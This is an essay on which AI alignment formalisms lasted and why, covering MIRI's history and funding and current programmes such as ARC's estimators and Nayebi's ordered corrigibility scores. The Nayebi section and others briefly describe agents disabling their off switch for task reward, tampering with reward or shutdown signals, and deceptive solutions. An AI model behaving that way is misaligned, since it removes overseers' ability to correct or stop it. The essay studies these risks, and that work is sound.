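The overoptimization experiments used the same setup as InstructGPT, with GPT-3 models first trained on human demonstrations. Causal influence diagrams get "partly" because a developer can draw one from a system's design, but Everitt and colleagues assumed perfect rationality, which they called almost always unrealistic. Quantilizers also get "partly". They need only a score and a base policy to sample from, but they predate the first RLHF experiments on language models by three years.

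The other six formalisms lack this trait, and four of them are still in use. The Goodhart taxonomy applies to any metric and describes no training procedure. Debate in ordinary language was not feasible in 2018, when Irving and colleagues wrote that open-ended dialogue models were still far from human performance.

The quantilizer came closer to later practice than any of these four, so a lack of realism doesn't explain why developers did without its guarantee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, suggests a different reason. It cites Taylor's work for the idea of agents that optimize "less strongly", but doesn't expect the method's benefits to justify restricting all of an agent's planning and execution. It considers short-sighted training such as MONA more promising.

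Closeness to real training is associated with passing one of the four tests, the prediction test. Causal influence diagrams and overoptimization curves are the only formalisms that clearly pass it, and both were at least partly close to real training. This link is almost true by definition, since a formalism that describes a training run also specifies what to measure.

### Does use come first?

Formalisms gain empirical contact as people use them. Causal influence diagrams had no experiments in 2019, and their best ones came from MONA six years later. Carey tested quantilizers three years after Taylor's paper, and *AssistanceZero* appeared nine years after the first assistance games. Scoring the formalisms today would make empirical contact look much more important than it was, because four of the six lasting ones now clearly have it, compared with one at publication.

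Use can also lead to revision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) found that the 2019 definitions overstated incentives because they included events an agent cannot bring about. For example, a recommender could have an incentive to intervene on a user's original opinions, which no post can change. The revised definitions exclude such events. *Agent Incentives* (2021) then proved criteria that identify exactly which graphs allow each kind of incentive. Researchers found the flaw because they were still working with the definitions. Formalisms that nobody uses are rarely revised, so they rarely get the chance to pass the revision test.

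The curves show that theory and experiment influenced each other. Gao and colleagues drew on earlier theory, including a 2020 toy model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that had produced very similar curves. Gao's measurements then gave later theorists something to explain. For example, Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much optimization a dataset can support. A common cause, such as a well-funded laboratory, could also produce both a formalism's experiments and its users.

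### What nine cases can show

Nine cases are too few to separate the traits. All three formalisms that were at least partly close to real training were also modest, so the table can't show what closeness does for an ambitious one. The result also depends on small scoring choices. If the quantilizer counted as lasting because best-of-n has the same bound, all four modest formalisms would have lasted, and modesty would seem to be what mattered. But that pattern would arise by chance 28% of the time even if modesty made no difference.

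Selection bias is a worse problem. All nine formalisms, including the dormant ones, are in the table because people still discuss them, and whoever scores them already knows which ones lasted. Everitt and colleagues' survey of related work lists formal models of agents that tamper with their reward, observations or shut-down signal, often built to study one kind of incentive. Most of these are missing from the table. If many were modest and close to real training but soon forgotten, the traits would predict much less than they appear to in the table.

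A fair test would begin with a list of papers chosen without hindsight. Researchers could take the agendas from one year, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), and collect every formal paper that responded to them. People unfamiliar with the field's history would score each paper's traits from its original text. Others would apply the four tests to each paper at the same age, say ten years, using rules fixed in advance.

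A set of about 100 papers is manageable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analysed 94 alignment papers, although it studied what they assume about human values. If 30% of papers with a trait last, compared with 10% of those without it, a study would need about 60 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers might therefore need agendas from several years.

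### Piecemeal adoption

Many people used these formalisms without accepting the theory around them. *Embedded Agency* presents the Goodhart taxonomy as part of a larger theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* draws on the taxonomy's four modes in a study of the harm metrics do in business and online, without relying on that theory. Gao and colleagues used the modes to interpret their coefficients, and cited Taylor's paper only as one proposal for reducing overoptimization.

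Later work also reused quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and co-authors, applied them to faulty reward signals and examined whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* rewrote the quantilizer as a single formula that needs no arbitrary rule for ties, to analyse it alongside other ways of making decisions. Tiling agents offered much less to reuse. Researchers in open-source game theory used Löb's theorem, which is decades older than the programme, but not the agents themselves.

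This candidate trait fits the table better than the other three, but logical induction is a problem for it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) discusses the market construction purely as mathematics and calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. A reader in 2016 could have predicted this, because the criterion can be stated without mentioning AI safety. Logical induction was easy to borrow, but it didn't gain many users in alignment, where it also had to solve a problem that somebody had.

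This trait is also hard to score fairly, because the best evidence that people can borrow part of a theory is that they have done so. One could instead count the assumptions about agents that a reader must accept before using a definition. The Goodhart taxonomy requires none, while the original tiling results require an agent that acts only on proof.

Researchers can also borrow a formalism without its guarantee, as Hahm and colleagues did when they had language models draw causal influence diagrams without applying an incentive criterion.

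## Do funding and timing explain the pattern better?

Researchers borrow from a formalism only if they have heard of it and have a use for it, and both depend partly on funding and timing. Funding and timing might therefore explain which formalisms lasted, with the traits mattering little. On this explanation, a formalism lasted if a laboratory with models and staff took it up, or if it appeared shortly before language-model training gave it a use. Tiling agents and logical induction would have faded because they came from a small nonprofit, MIRI, at a time when nobody could test them.

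### Employers and dates

Organizations publish budgets and grants but rarely report what they spent on a single formalism, so the best record of sponsorship is the authors' main affiliation at the time of publication.

| Formalism | Authors' main base | First substantial experiment | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents (2013) | MIRI | None yet | No |
| Quantilizers (2016) | MIRI | 2019, simulated tasks | Only as best-of-n |
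| Assistance games (2016) | University of California, Berkeley | 2025, Minecraft-like world | Yes |
| Logical induction (2016) | MIRI | None of the full criterion | No |
| Goodhart taxonomy (2018) | MIRI | None, though the 2022 curves use its terms | Yes, as vocabulary |
| Debate (2018) | OpenAI | 2023, language-model debaters | Yes |
| Causal influence diagrams (2019) | DeepMind | 2025, MONA | Yes |
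| Power-seeking theorems (2019) | Oregon State University | None of the theorems themselves | Yes |
| Overoptimization curves (2022) | OpenAI | 2022, in the original paper | Yes |

Whether a formalism came from MIRI is a better predictor of whether it lasted than any of the traits. All five formalisms from elsewhere are still in use, compared with one of MIRI's four. If the six lasting formalisms were spread over the nine at random, a split this uneven would happen about one time in 21. Date is an equally good predictor, since all five formalisms from 2018 or later have lasted, compared with one of the four earlier ones. The claim about laboratories has weaker support. All three formalisms from OpenAI and DeepMind lasted, but so did three of the other six, and chance alone would produce that pattern 24% of the time.

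The odds of one in 21 make the explanation look stronger than it is, because anyone can find a striking split after seeing the outcomes. They would also rise to one in six if the quantilizer counted as lasting. The three formalisms that didn't last are the same in both splits. All three came from MIRI before 2018 and they shared some authors, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

Only the curves fit the idea that a formalism has to arrive just before a use for it appears. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published them in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many other developers soon had their own reward models to worry about. Having models to measure probably helped too. The later scaling work by Rafailov, Aouad and their colleagues starts from the measured curves rather than from the earlier toy model.

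The other lasting formalisms either went years without a substantial experiment or still have none. Researchers needed funding in the meantime, so a sponsor's patience may matter more than good timing.

### MIRI's changing priorities

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described the institute's history in a January 2024 strategy update on the EA Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities focused on existential risk and reasoning well. Research on idealized agents, which MIRI called Agent Foundations, was a main focus only from 2013 to 2016. Tiling agents, quantilizers and logical induction all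 date from those four years.

In their 2014 agenda, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI's researchers argued that doing theoretical work then would make aligned systems easier to design later. But MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new directions alongside that agenda, and these became its main effort. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described these directions as building software to test the researchers' intuitions and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks.

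Soares also gave reasons for MIRI's new policy of not disclosing most results. He thought the institute didn't have time to explain half-finished ideas, and its researchers reported thinking more freely when they didn't have to worry that an idea might help someone build dangerous systems sooner. He added that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and were "not supposed to", because its purpose was to make the people who developed it less confused. By that standard, having few outside users wasn't a failure. His remark also implies that MIRI's leaders weren't trying very hard to find any.

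In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the new directions had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. For the next two years, MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team the same size. In 2023 it began shifting its priorities to policy and public communication.

MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered turning the team into an independent group with restricted funding, but decided against it.

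A fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Bourgon's more precise account shows how short the period of mostly formal work was.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the decline. *2018 in review* gives MIRI's 2017 budget as $2.1 million and its 2018 spending as $3.75 million. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and never fell below $5.4 million a year between 2019 and 2024. When MIRI parted with the Agent Foundations team, it hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019. MIRI (2024) explained in its end-of-year update that it hadn't needed one because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions.

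### How much of the decline was withheld work?

Soares expected the non-disclosure policy to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer chances to find collaborators, less outside feedback and slower progress by researchers elsewhere. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that his impression was that the policy did slow research, because secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

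The clearest candidate for a missing result is a solution to the tiling problem. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem, and that a paper would be out soon "or, at least, eventually". In May 2019 MIRI still called the paper forthcoming. If the solution was sound, researchers in the programme went without an answer they had wanted since 2013. Soares attributed the delay to not spending much time writing papers, which is a matter of priorities as much as secrecy.

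Garrabrant's forecasts give a rough idea of how much else was missing. He had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five research areas on a scale where 1 meant limited, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest, and he gave no area more than a 3. When he later scored the published work, it matched his forecast in two areas and fell short in three, for a total of 8 points against a predicted 12. MIRI pointed out that more of the research had stayed private than he expected and warned against treating the scores as a measure of overall progress. The shortfall could come from slow research, secrecy or both.

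Secrecy can't explain much of what happened to logical induction. The paper was public two years before the policy began, and in 2018 MIRI presented the result to a workshop of economic theorists.

There is also little sign that MIRI was hiding a mature theory of agents, though outsiders can't rule it out because most of its other research was private too. The private work that most excited its leaders was on the new directions, which they themselves gave up on. The tiling theorems that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 still need very strong assumptions. Most work on tiling had also stopped by 2015, three years before the policy began.

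### Same authors, different outcomes

Comparing formalisms by the same person at the same institute removes much of the difference in sponsorship. Garrabrant co-wrote logical induction in 2016 and posted his Goodhart taxonomy in December 2017. MIRI invested far more in logical induction. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The taxonomy began as a forum post, yet more people outside the original circle use it. If investment produced users, logical induction should have more of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a researcher can learn the taxonomy's four labels in an afternoon and use them loosely.

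Jessica Taylor's work is a better test because she published quantilizers and co-wrote logical induction in the same year and for the same employer. Quantilizers did get some further support from MIRI's circle, including two 2018 posts by Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, on computing them for Markov decision processes. But the idea is still around mainly because engineers arrived at best-of-n independently, which nobody has done with logical induction's market.

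The difference can't come from Taylor's reputation or employer, or from the year of publication. It more likely comes from what the two formalisms are for. Anyone who optimizes against a flawed score needs a way to stay close to familiar behaviour, whereas developers could train language models without a price for every mathematical statement. Language-model training arrived at the same time for both formalisms, but only the first was useful for it, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference.

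Some researchers changed sponsors. Paul Christiano worked on self-referential probabilities with MIRI's researchers and later co-wrote the debate paper at OpenAI. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, later co-wrote the power-seeking theorems. In both cases the later formalism lasted and the earlier one didn't, as the sponsorship explanation predicts. But Christiano and Critch also changed subject, so we can't tell from their careers which change mattered.

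### Debate's sponsors

Debate best supports the funding explanation, because one of its inventors, Geoffrey Irving, has always had a well-funded employer. He was at OpenAI when he and his co-authors proposed debate, then worked on doubly-efficient debate at DeepMind, and later worked on prover-estimator debate as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Irving's colleagues on AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts its initial funding at over £15 million in July 2025, rising to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. The fund had more than 800 applicants. The new money included £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the amount as $7.5 million, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to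 independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) dates the commitment to 19 February.

Most of this money does not fund debate. The three projects that AISI describes in detail concern an AI system that explains its reasoning, the economics of incentives, and a more predictable way to train neural networks. Only the first is close to debate, because one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

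In June 2026 Irving and several members of AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, to found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments. A month later Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, promised $108 million outright and $52 million more depending on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The total is about 20 times what MIRI spent in its most expensive year. It isn't all for debate, since the founders list scalable oversight, the area that includes debate, as one of five they might pursue.

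### Did money follow merit?

The large public funding can't have produced debate's main results, because it arrived seven or eight years after the first theorem. Company salaries paid for the early work and may have been decisive. Irving could keep returning to debate through two changes of employer, while Demski set up a page for monthly donations at the end of his time at MIRI.

The founders' reputations must have counted heavily in the later funding, apart from the merit of debate itself. Resolution's founders present Irving's early role in RLHF and his leadership of teams that built language models among their main qualifications, and mention debate more briefly. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirming the grant, which is too short to learn much about whether debate works. The founders also write that no theory-focused nonprofit has yet affected how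 developers train the largest models. This claim supports their case for a new organization, but it fits the record of the nine formalisms. Theories from OpenAI and DeepMind haven't clearly changed practice either.

MIRI's finances come closest to an experiment on the effect of funding, because some of its money arrived for reasons unrelated to its research. Cryptocurrency prices peaked in December 2017, and cryptocurrency made up 42% of that year's donations. In 2018 donations fell by 12%, to just over $5.1 million, and the cryptocurrency share fell to 23%. By these figures, donors gave about $2.4 million in cryptocurrency in 2017, more than the institute's budget for that year.

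With the windfall, MIRI spent nearly $1 million more in 2018 than it had planned, on recruitment workshops, internships, higher salaries and a new office. MIRI (2019) reported that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. But none of this gave the formalisms more outside users. This is a weak test of whether funding matters, since MIRI aimed most of the growth at its new directions and adopted its non-disclosure policy in the same year.

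MIRI still received large gifts after it had turned away from mathematics. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, which roughly tripled the institute's reserves. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 under its earlier name. His money has therefore supported the institute that developed the formalisms that faded, the campaign that replaced them and the organization that now employs debate's best-known theorist. This funding is better evidence of which people and causes he trusted than of which mathematics was useful.

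### What nobody can separate yet

The effect of a formalism's sponsor is hard to separate from the effect of its traits because sponsors choose people with particular interests. Soares wrote that progress on MIRI's older agenda had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, and he thought that systems built like today's would be too opaque to align. An institute with those views was likely to produce theories of ideal agents. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind could run training experiments, so they had more reason to write about training. The two formalisms that clearly passed the prediction test both came from those laboratories, so their sponsors could explain the result just as well as their closeness to real training.

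Sponsorship seems to matter most for how long people keep working and whether they can run large tests. MONA needed DeepMind's models, and Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to MIRI's decision about his team and the search for new funding. Sponsorship explains much less about why Taylor's two formalisms fared differently, or why assistance games and the power-seeking theorems, both from universities, lasted.

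Agent foundations and debate now have the same employer, which makes a better comparison possible. Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue MIRI's tradition at Resolution. If sponsorship was the main obstacle, the team's formalisms should start to gain users outside its own circle. Debate started eight years earlier, and Gillen doubts that most safety research, including his team's, will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The fairest measure is therefore how many outsiders build on the team's new definitions within two or three years, compared with how many built on debate in its first two or three years.

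## Which current formal programmes resemble the ones that lasted?

The Agent Foundations team at Resolution is too new to judge, but five other programmes have published enough to compare with the nine older formalisms. Singular learning theory and the heuristic arguments of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) look most like the overoptimization curves, because both involve measurements on neural networks. The learning-theoretic agenda looks most like logical induction. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and Aran Nayebi's complexity-theoretic results are harder to place.

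| Programme | Checked prediction | Describes systems now trained | Part that outsiders could use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's heuristic arguments | Yes, on untrained networks | Partly | Formulas for tracking activations |
| Singular learning theory | Partly | Yes | A measure of a network's complexity |
| Safeguarded AI | No | Partly, through the code they write | Proof tools |
| Nayebi's results | No | No | Rewards in strict order |
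| Learning-theoretic agenda | No | No | Theorems about repeated choices |

These entries are judgments, and so are the signs of success or failure by 2029 suggested below. Nine past cases can't show that any trait makes a formalism last, so a programme can score well here and still fade. The five programmes have nearly the same entries in the last column.

### Heuristic arguments: predicting a network without running it

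ARC, a nonprofit, tries to calculate a neural network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Its researchers call this kind of calculation mechanistic. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) illustrates the approach by estimating how many valid Sudoku grids exist. In a randomly filled grid, a given row, column or block contains every digit once with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.1%. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose blocks are already correct gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

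Neither estimate accounts for how rows crossing the same blocks constrain each other. Counting each set of three such rows together, and doing the same for the columns, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is less than 1% from the true count. The accuracy of a heuristic argument therefore depends on which dependencies it includes.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets a target for such estimates, the matching sampling principle. It states that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic estimate of the average output is at least as good as random sampling. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) offers a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

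*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that beats sampling on simple layered networks whose weights are still random. The algorithm starts from the distribution of inputs and, at each layer, updates the mean, the correlations and the higher-order departures from a normal distribution. A single unit shows why this can work. If it receives a standard normal input and outputs the larger of that input and zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples has a typical error of 0.006.

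For a network with n units per layer and a tolerated error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the network is wide and ε is small. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most detail did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because the team hadn't optimized the code for hardware.

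The theory made testable predictions. If the algorithm tracks departures up to order K, its squared error should shrink as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width, so for K = 3 doubling the width should cut the error to an eighth. The measured errors followed this curve in wide networks. The theory also implied that the error would stop shrinking with width without two adjustments to the algorithm, and that is what happened.

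Rare outputs matter most for safety. An event that happens twice in a million runs will usually not appear in 5,700 samples. With about as much arithmetic as those samples take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error below 30%.

All of this concerns networks before training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and describes trained networks as the much harder inductive step. Training creates dependencies between units, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. In Gabriel Wu's tests on small trained language models, his calculations beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs but lost to importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects for having done so. Winer adds that ARC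 needs a way to handle real users' inputs, which no formula describes, and a definition of the behaviour to reward.

ARC's conjectures are at least precise enough to refute. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found several cases where this holds, but in December they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimate match sampling.

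In *Returning to ARC*, executive director Paul Christiano calls ARC's work a backup in case existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. He doesn't claim that the work is ready for present models. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

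It would be a good sign if, by 2029, people outside ARC could use a mechanistic estimate to beat importance sampling on the rare outputs of a trained language model, with the same amount of compute. If the best results are still about networks with random weights, the programme will probably have faded as an approach to alignment, even if others use its formulas.

### Singular learning theory: how much freedom the data leave

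Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the shape of the set they form. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) defines λ using the settings that are close to a trained network's weights and have a loss, or training error, within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks like ε^λ.

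Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings within ε of the minimum loss form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, and the settings form a strip whose area shrinks like √ε, so λ = ½. In general, λ = d/2 if the data fix all d weights, and each direction the data leave free lowers λ.

The coefficient λ matters for alignment because two solutions can have the same training loss and behave differently on new inputs. *Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of them Bayesian learning favours. With n training examples, the probability of a solution falls roughly as n^−λ. Given a million examples, a solution with λ lower by 1 is about a million times as probable as another with the same loss. The other becomes more probable only if its loss is lower by more than (ln n)/n per example,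 which is about 0.000014.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes evidence that the coefficient can distinguish between models trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar. This is a measurement on real networks, but it does not yet predict what any of them will do. *Patterning* also works in reverse, aiming for a chosen structure by measuring how a network's structure responds to its training data.

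The work on billion-parameter models tries to connect λ with the mechanisms that interpretability researchers identify by switching off parts of a network. If the two correspond, developers could measure during training when and where a mechanism forms. One obstacle is that nobody has an independent account of a pretrained language model's mechanisms to check the match against.

Two further gaps separate the theory from a deployed model. Watanabe's results describe Bayesian learning, but developers train with gradient descent, which may never reach the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. Also, λ is a single number, so it could not distinguish an honest solution from a deceptive one if both had the same value of λ and the same loss.

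The programme's defenders need to appeal to future systems less than defenders of the other programmes do, because they can already estimate λ for large networks. They argue that monitoring how capabilities develop requires this kind of measurement. They could support that claim by 2029 if they used λ during a training run to forecast that a specified capability was forming, before ordinary tests detected it, and then confirmed the forecast. If λ still only describes changes that the loss curve has already shown, developers will have little reason to compute it.

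### Safeguarded AI: proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal that a powerful system should act only where a checkable proof limits the risk. David Dalrymple and co-authors set it out in 2024, and Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. The approach needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification.

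Suppose a tank overflows at level 20 and now stands at level 10. Each minute, a controller makes the level fall by one with probability 2/3 and rise by one with probability 1/3. Give each level k the value V = 2^(k − 20). The average value a minute later is

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V

The value starts at 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, and doesn't change on average. Since overflowing has a value of 1, the chance that the tank overflows before it empties is at most about 0.1%. An AI system may need a long search to find such a formula, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. The certificate is valid only if the model is right, though. If a fault made the level equally likely to rise or fall, the tank would overflow half the time.

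The programme has changed a lot since 2024. It originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeeper" systems that check such guarantees, according to Nora Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA (2025) explained in an interview why it stopped the machine-learning part of the plan. Dalrymple had expected to fund none of the applicants, because general AI progress would probably supply the capabilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to proof tools. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme's applications start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

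The thesis reports no measured results from the programme. The programme's best precedent is an American defence project in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter, and resisted sustained attacks by testers. People wrote the proofs for that software at great expense, and the programme is a bet that AI agents can write such proofs cheaply.

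That would make the code that AI systems write safer, but it wouldn't align the systems themselves. Aligning a general chat assistant would still require a mathematical model of how its answers affect millions of people and a specification of harm that those people would accept. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

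She responds to the lack of results by saying that the most important applications will come after the programme ends in late 2027, from people who build on its open-source tools. If she is right, by 2029 an organization that received no money from ARIA should be running software verified with those tools, and attackers should have failed to break the verified part. If the tools have no maintainers a year after the funding ends, the programme will have faded. Neither outcome would be much evidence for or against the 2024 proposal, which would need a developer or regulator to require certificates for deployment.

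### Nayebi's barriers and the order of rewards

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how much communication alignment requires. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), N agents, human or artificial, start with different beliefs about M objectives and exchange messages until their estimates probably agree to within ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, the number of bits they exchange grows at least as fast as

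M × N² × log(1/ε)

This requirement is mild by itself. For a million objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 27 million bits, or three megabytes, ignoring a constant factor. The severe bounds depend on D, the number of situations the objectives may need to distinguish. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the requirement for M objectives and N agents is at least proportional to M × N² × D. For agents with limited computing power that learn about rare events by sampling, it can grow as e^D. With D = 100, e^D is about 3 × 10⁴³.

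Nayebi concludes that nobody can align a system with all human values, and that designers should choose a small set. He adds that if the task is this hard for ideal agents, it will be at least as hard for real ones. But these results describe worst cases, and real values have regularities, so someone who knows what a person thinks of one kind of theft can guess what they think of many others. The lower bound for debate has the same limitation. Another objection is that training on existing text already supplies far more bits than the mild bound requires. Nayebi correctly answers that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, but existing text costs developers much less than fresh human ratings.

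*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes one small set of values. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and Nayebi gives it five separate scores in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

Suppose disabling the switch lowers an agent's second score by 1 point but raises its task score by 3. If training adds the scores, the agent gains by disabling the switch. If the second score instead has strict priority, no gain on the task can make up for the lost point. Nayebi proves that strict priority makes corrigible behaviour optimal in an extended version of the off-switch game, whatever mistakes the person makes. Nayebi also proves that over many steps the chance of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning.

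Nobody has shown how to train a language model this way at scale, which Nayebi calls an important open question. A trained network would only approximate each score, and a small error in the first could override everything below it. Another worry is that an agent comparing uncertain outcomes will almost never find two options exactly equal on the first score, and so will almost never consider the others. Nayebi replies that the safety scores check the next action and don't depend on long-range predictions. For example, waiting for approval satisfies the first score at once. The remaining difficulty is to train a system that treats these scores as short-term checks, much as MONA tries to do with approval.

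Nayebi proposes using the ordinary RLHF reward as the fifth score, so developers could adopt the ordering without accepting the communication theory. The proofs assume nothing about a system's architecture, and he intends them to cover both present and future systems. Outsiders could test that claim by 2029 by training two agents on the same tasks, one with a single combined reward and one with ordered scores, in settings where disabling the off switch increases reward. Under the theory, only the agent with the combined reward should learn to disable it. If nobody runs such a test, later authors will probably cite the bounds mostly as motivation.

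### The learning-theoretic agenda: planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on computing quantilizers in 2018, began the learning-theoretic agenda the same year. It tries to derive alignment guarantees from the mathematics of how agents learn. Its best-known part, infra-Bayesianism, addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian agents, which can learn reliably only if their hypotheses include a good description of their environment. An agent in the real world can't have such a hypothesis, because the world contains people, other AI systems and the agent itself.

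An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete, for example by stating that every second symbol in a sequence is zero and leaving the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose machine A pays €1 with a probability that can change on each play but stays between 30% and 90%, and machine B pays €1 with probability 40%. A Bayesian who averages A's range to 60% picks A. An infra-Bayesian picks B, because B guarantees an average of €0.40 and A only €0.30.

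The main theorems limit regret, which is how much less an agent earns while learning than it would have earned by choosing well from the start. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, for example, an agent might lose €100 over 10,000 rounds, an average of one cent per round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) is part of this work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines when an agent can compute such choices efficiently, and it cites a paper by Kosoy from the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field. Learning theorists can read these results without any interest in AI safety.

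*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also provides a first comparison with standard methods. Agents built to maximize worst-case performance should be expected to win on that measure, so the harder test is whether they do so without losing too much performance in ordinary conditions.

Developers don't train language models to choose among sets of hypotheses, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently at that scale. Even with an efficient method, a regret bound takes the reward as given. An agent with a perfect bound and a bad proxy would reliably pursue the proxy, so the agenda also needs a way to learn what people want.

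The case for the agenda is that any guarantee that depends on a complete model of the world will fail for advanced agents, so the mathematics has to come first and present language models are the wrong test. The same argument protected logical induction from contrary evidence, so a practical milestone matters more here than for the other four programmes. One such milestone would be for someone outside Kosoy's circle to use an infra-Bayesian bound to design a training method for a neural network by 2029. The network would have to withstand conditions that defeat existing robust methods. If papers keep appearing at learning-theory conferences but nobody has trained such a network by then, the mathematics may be advancing without being used in alignment.
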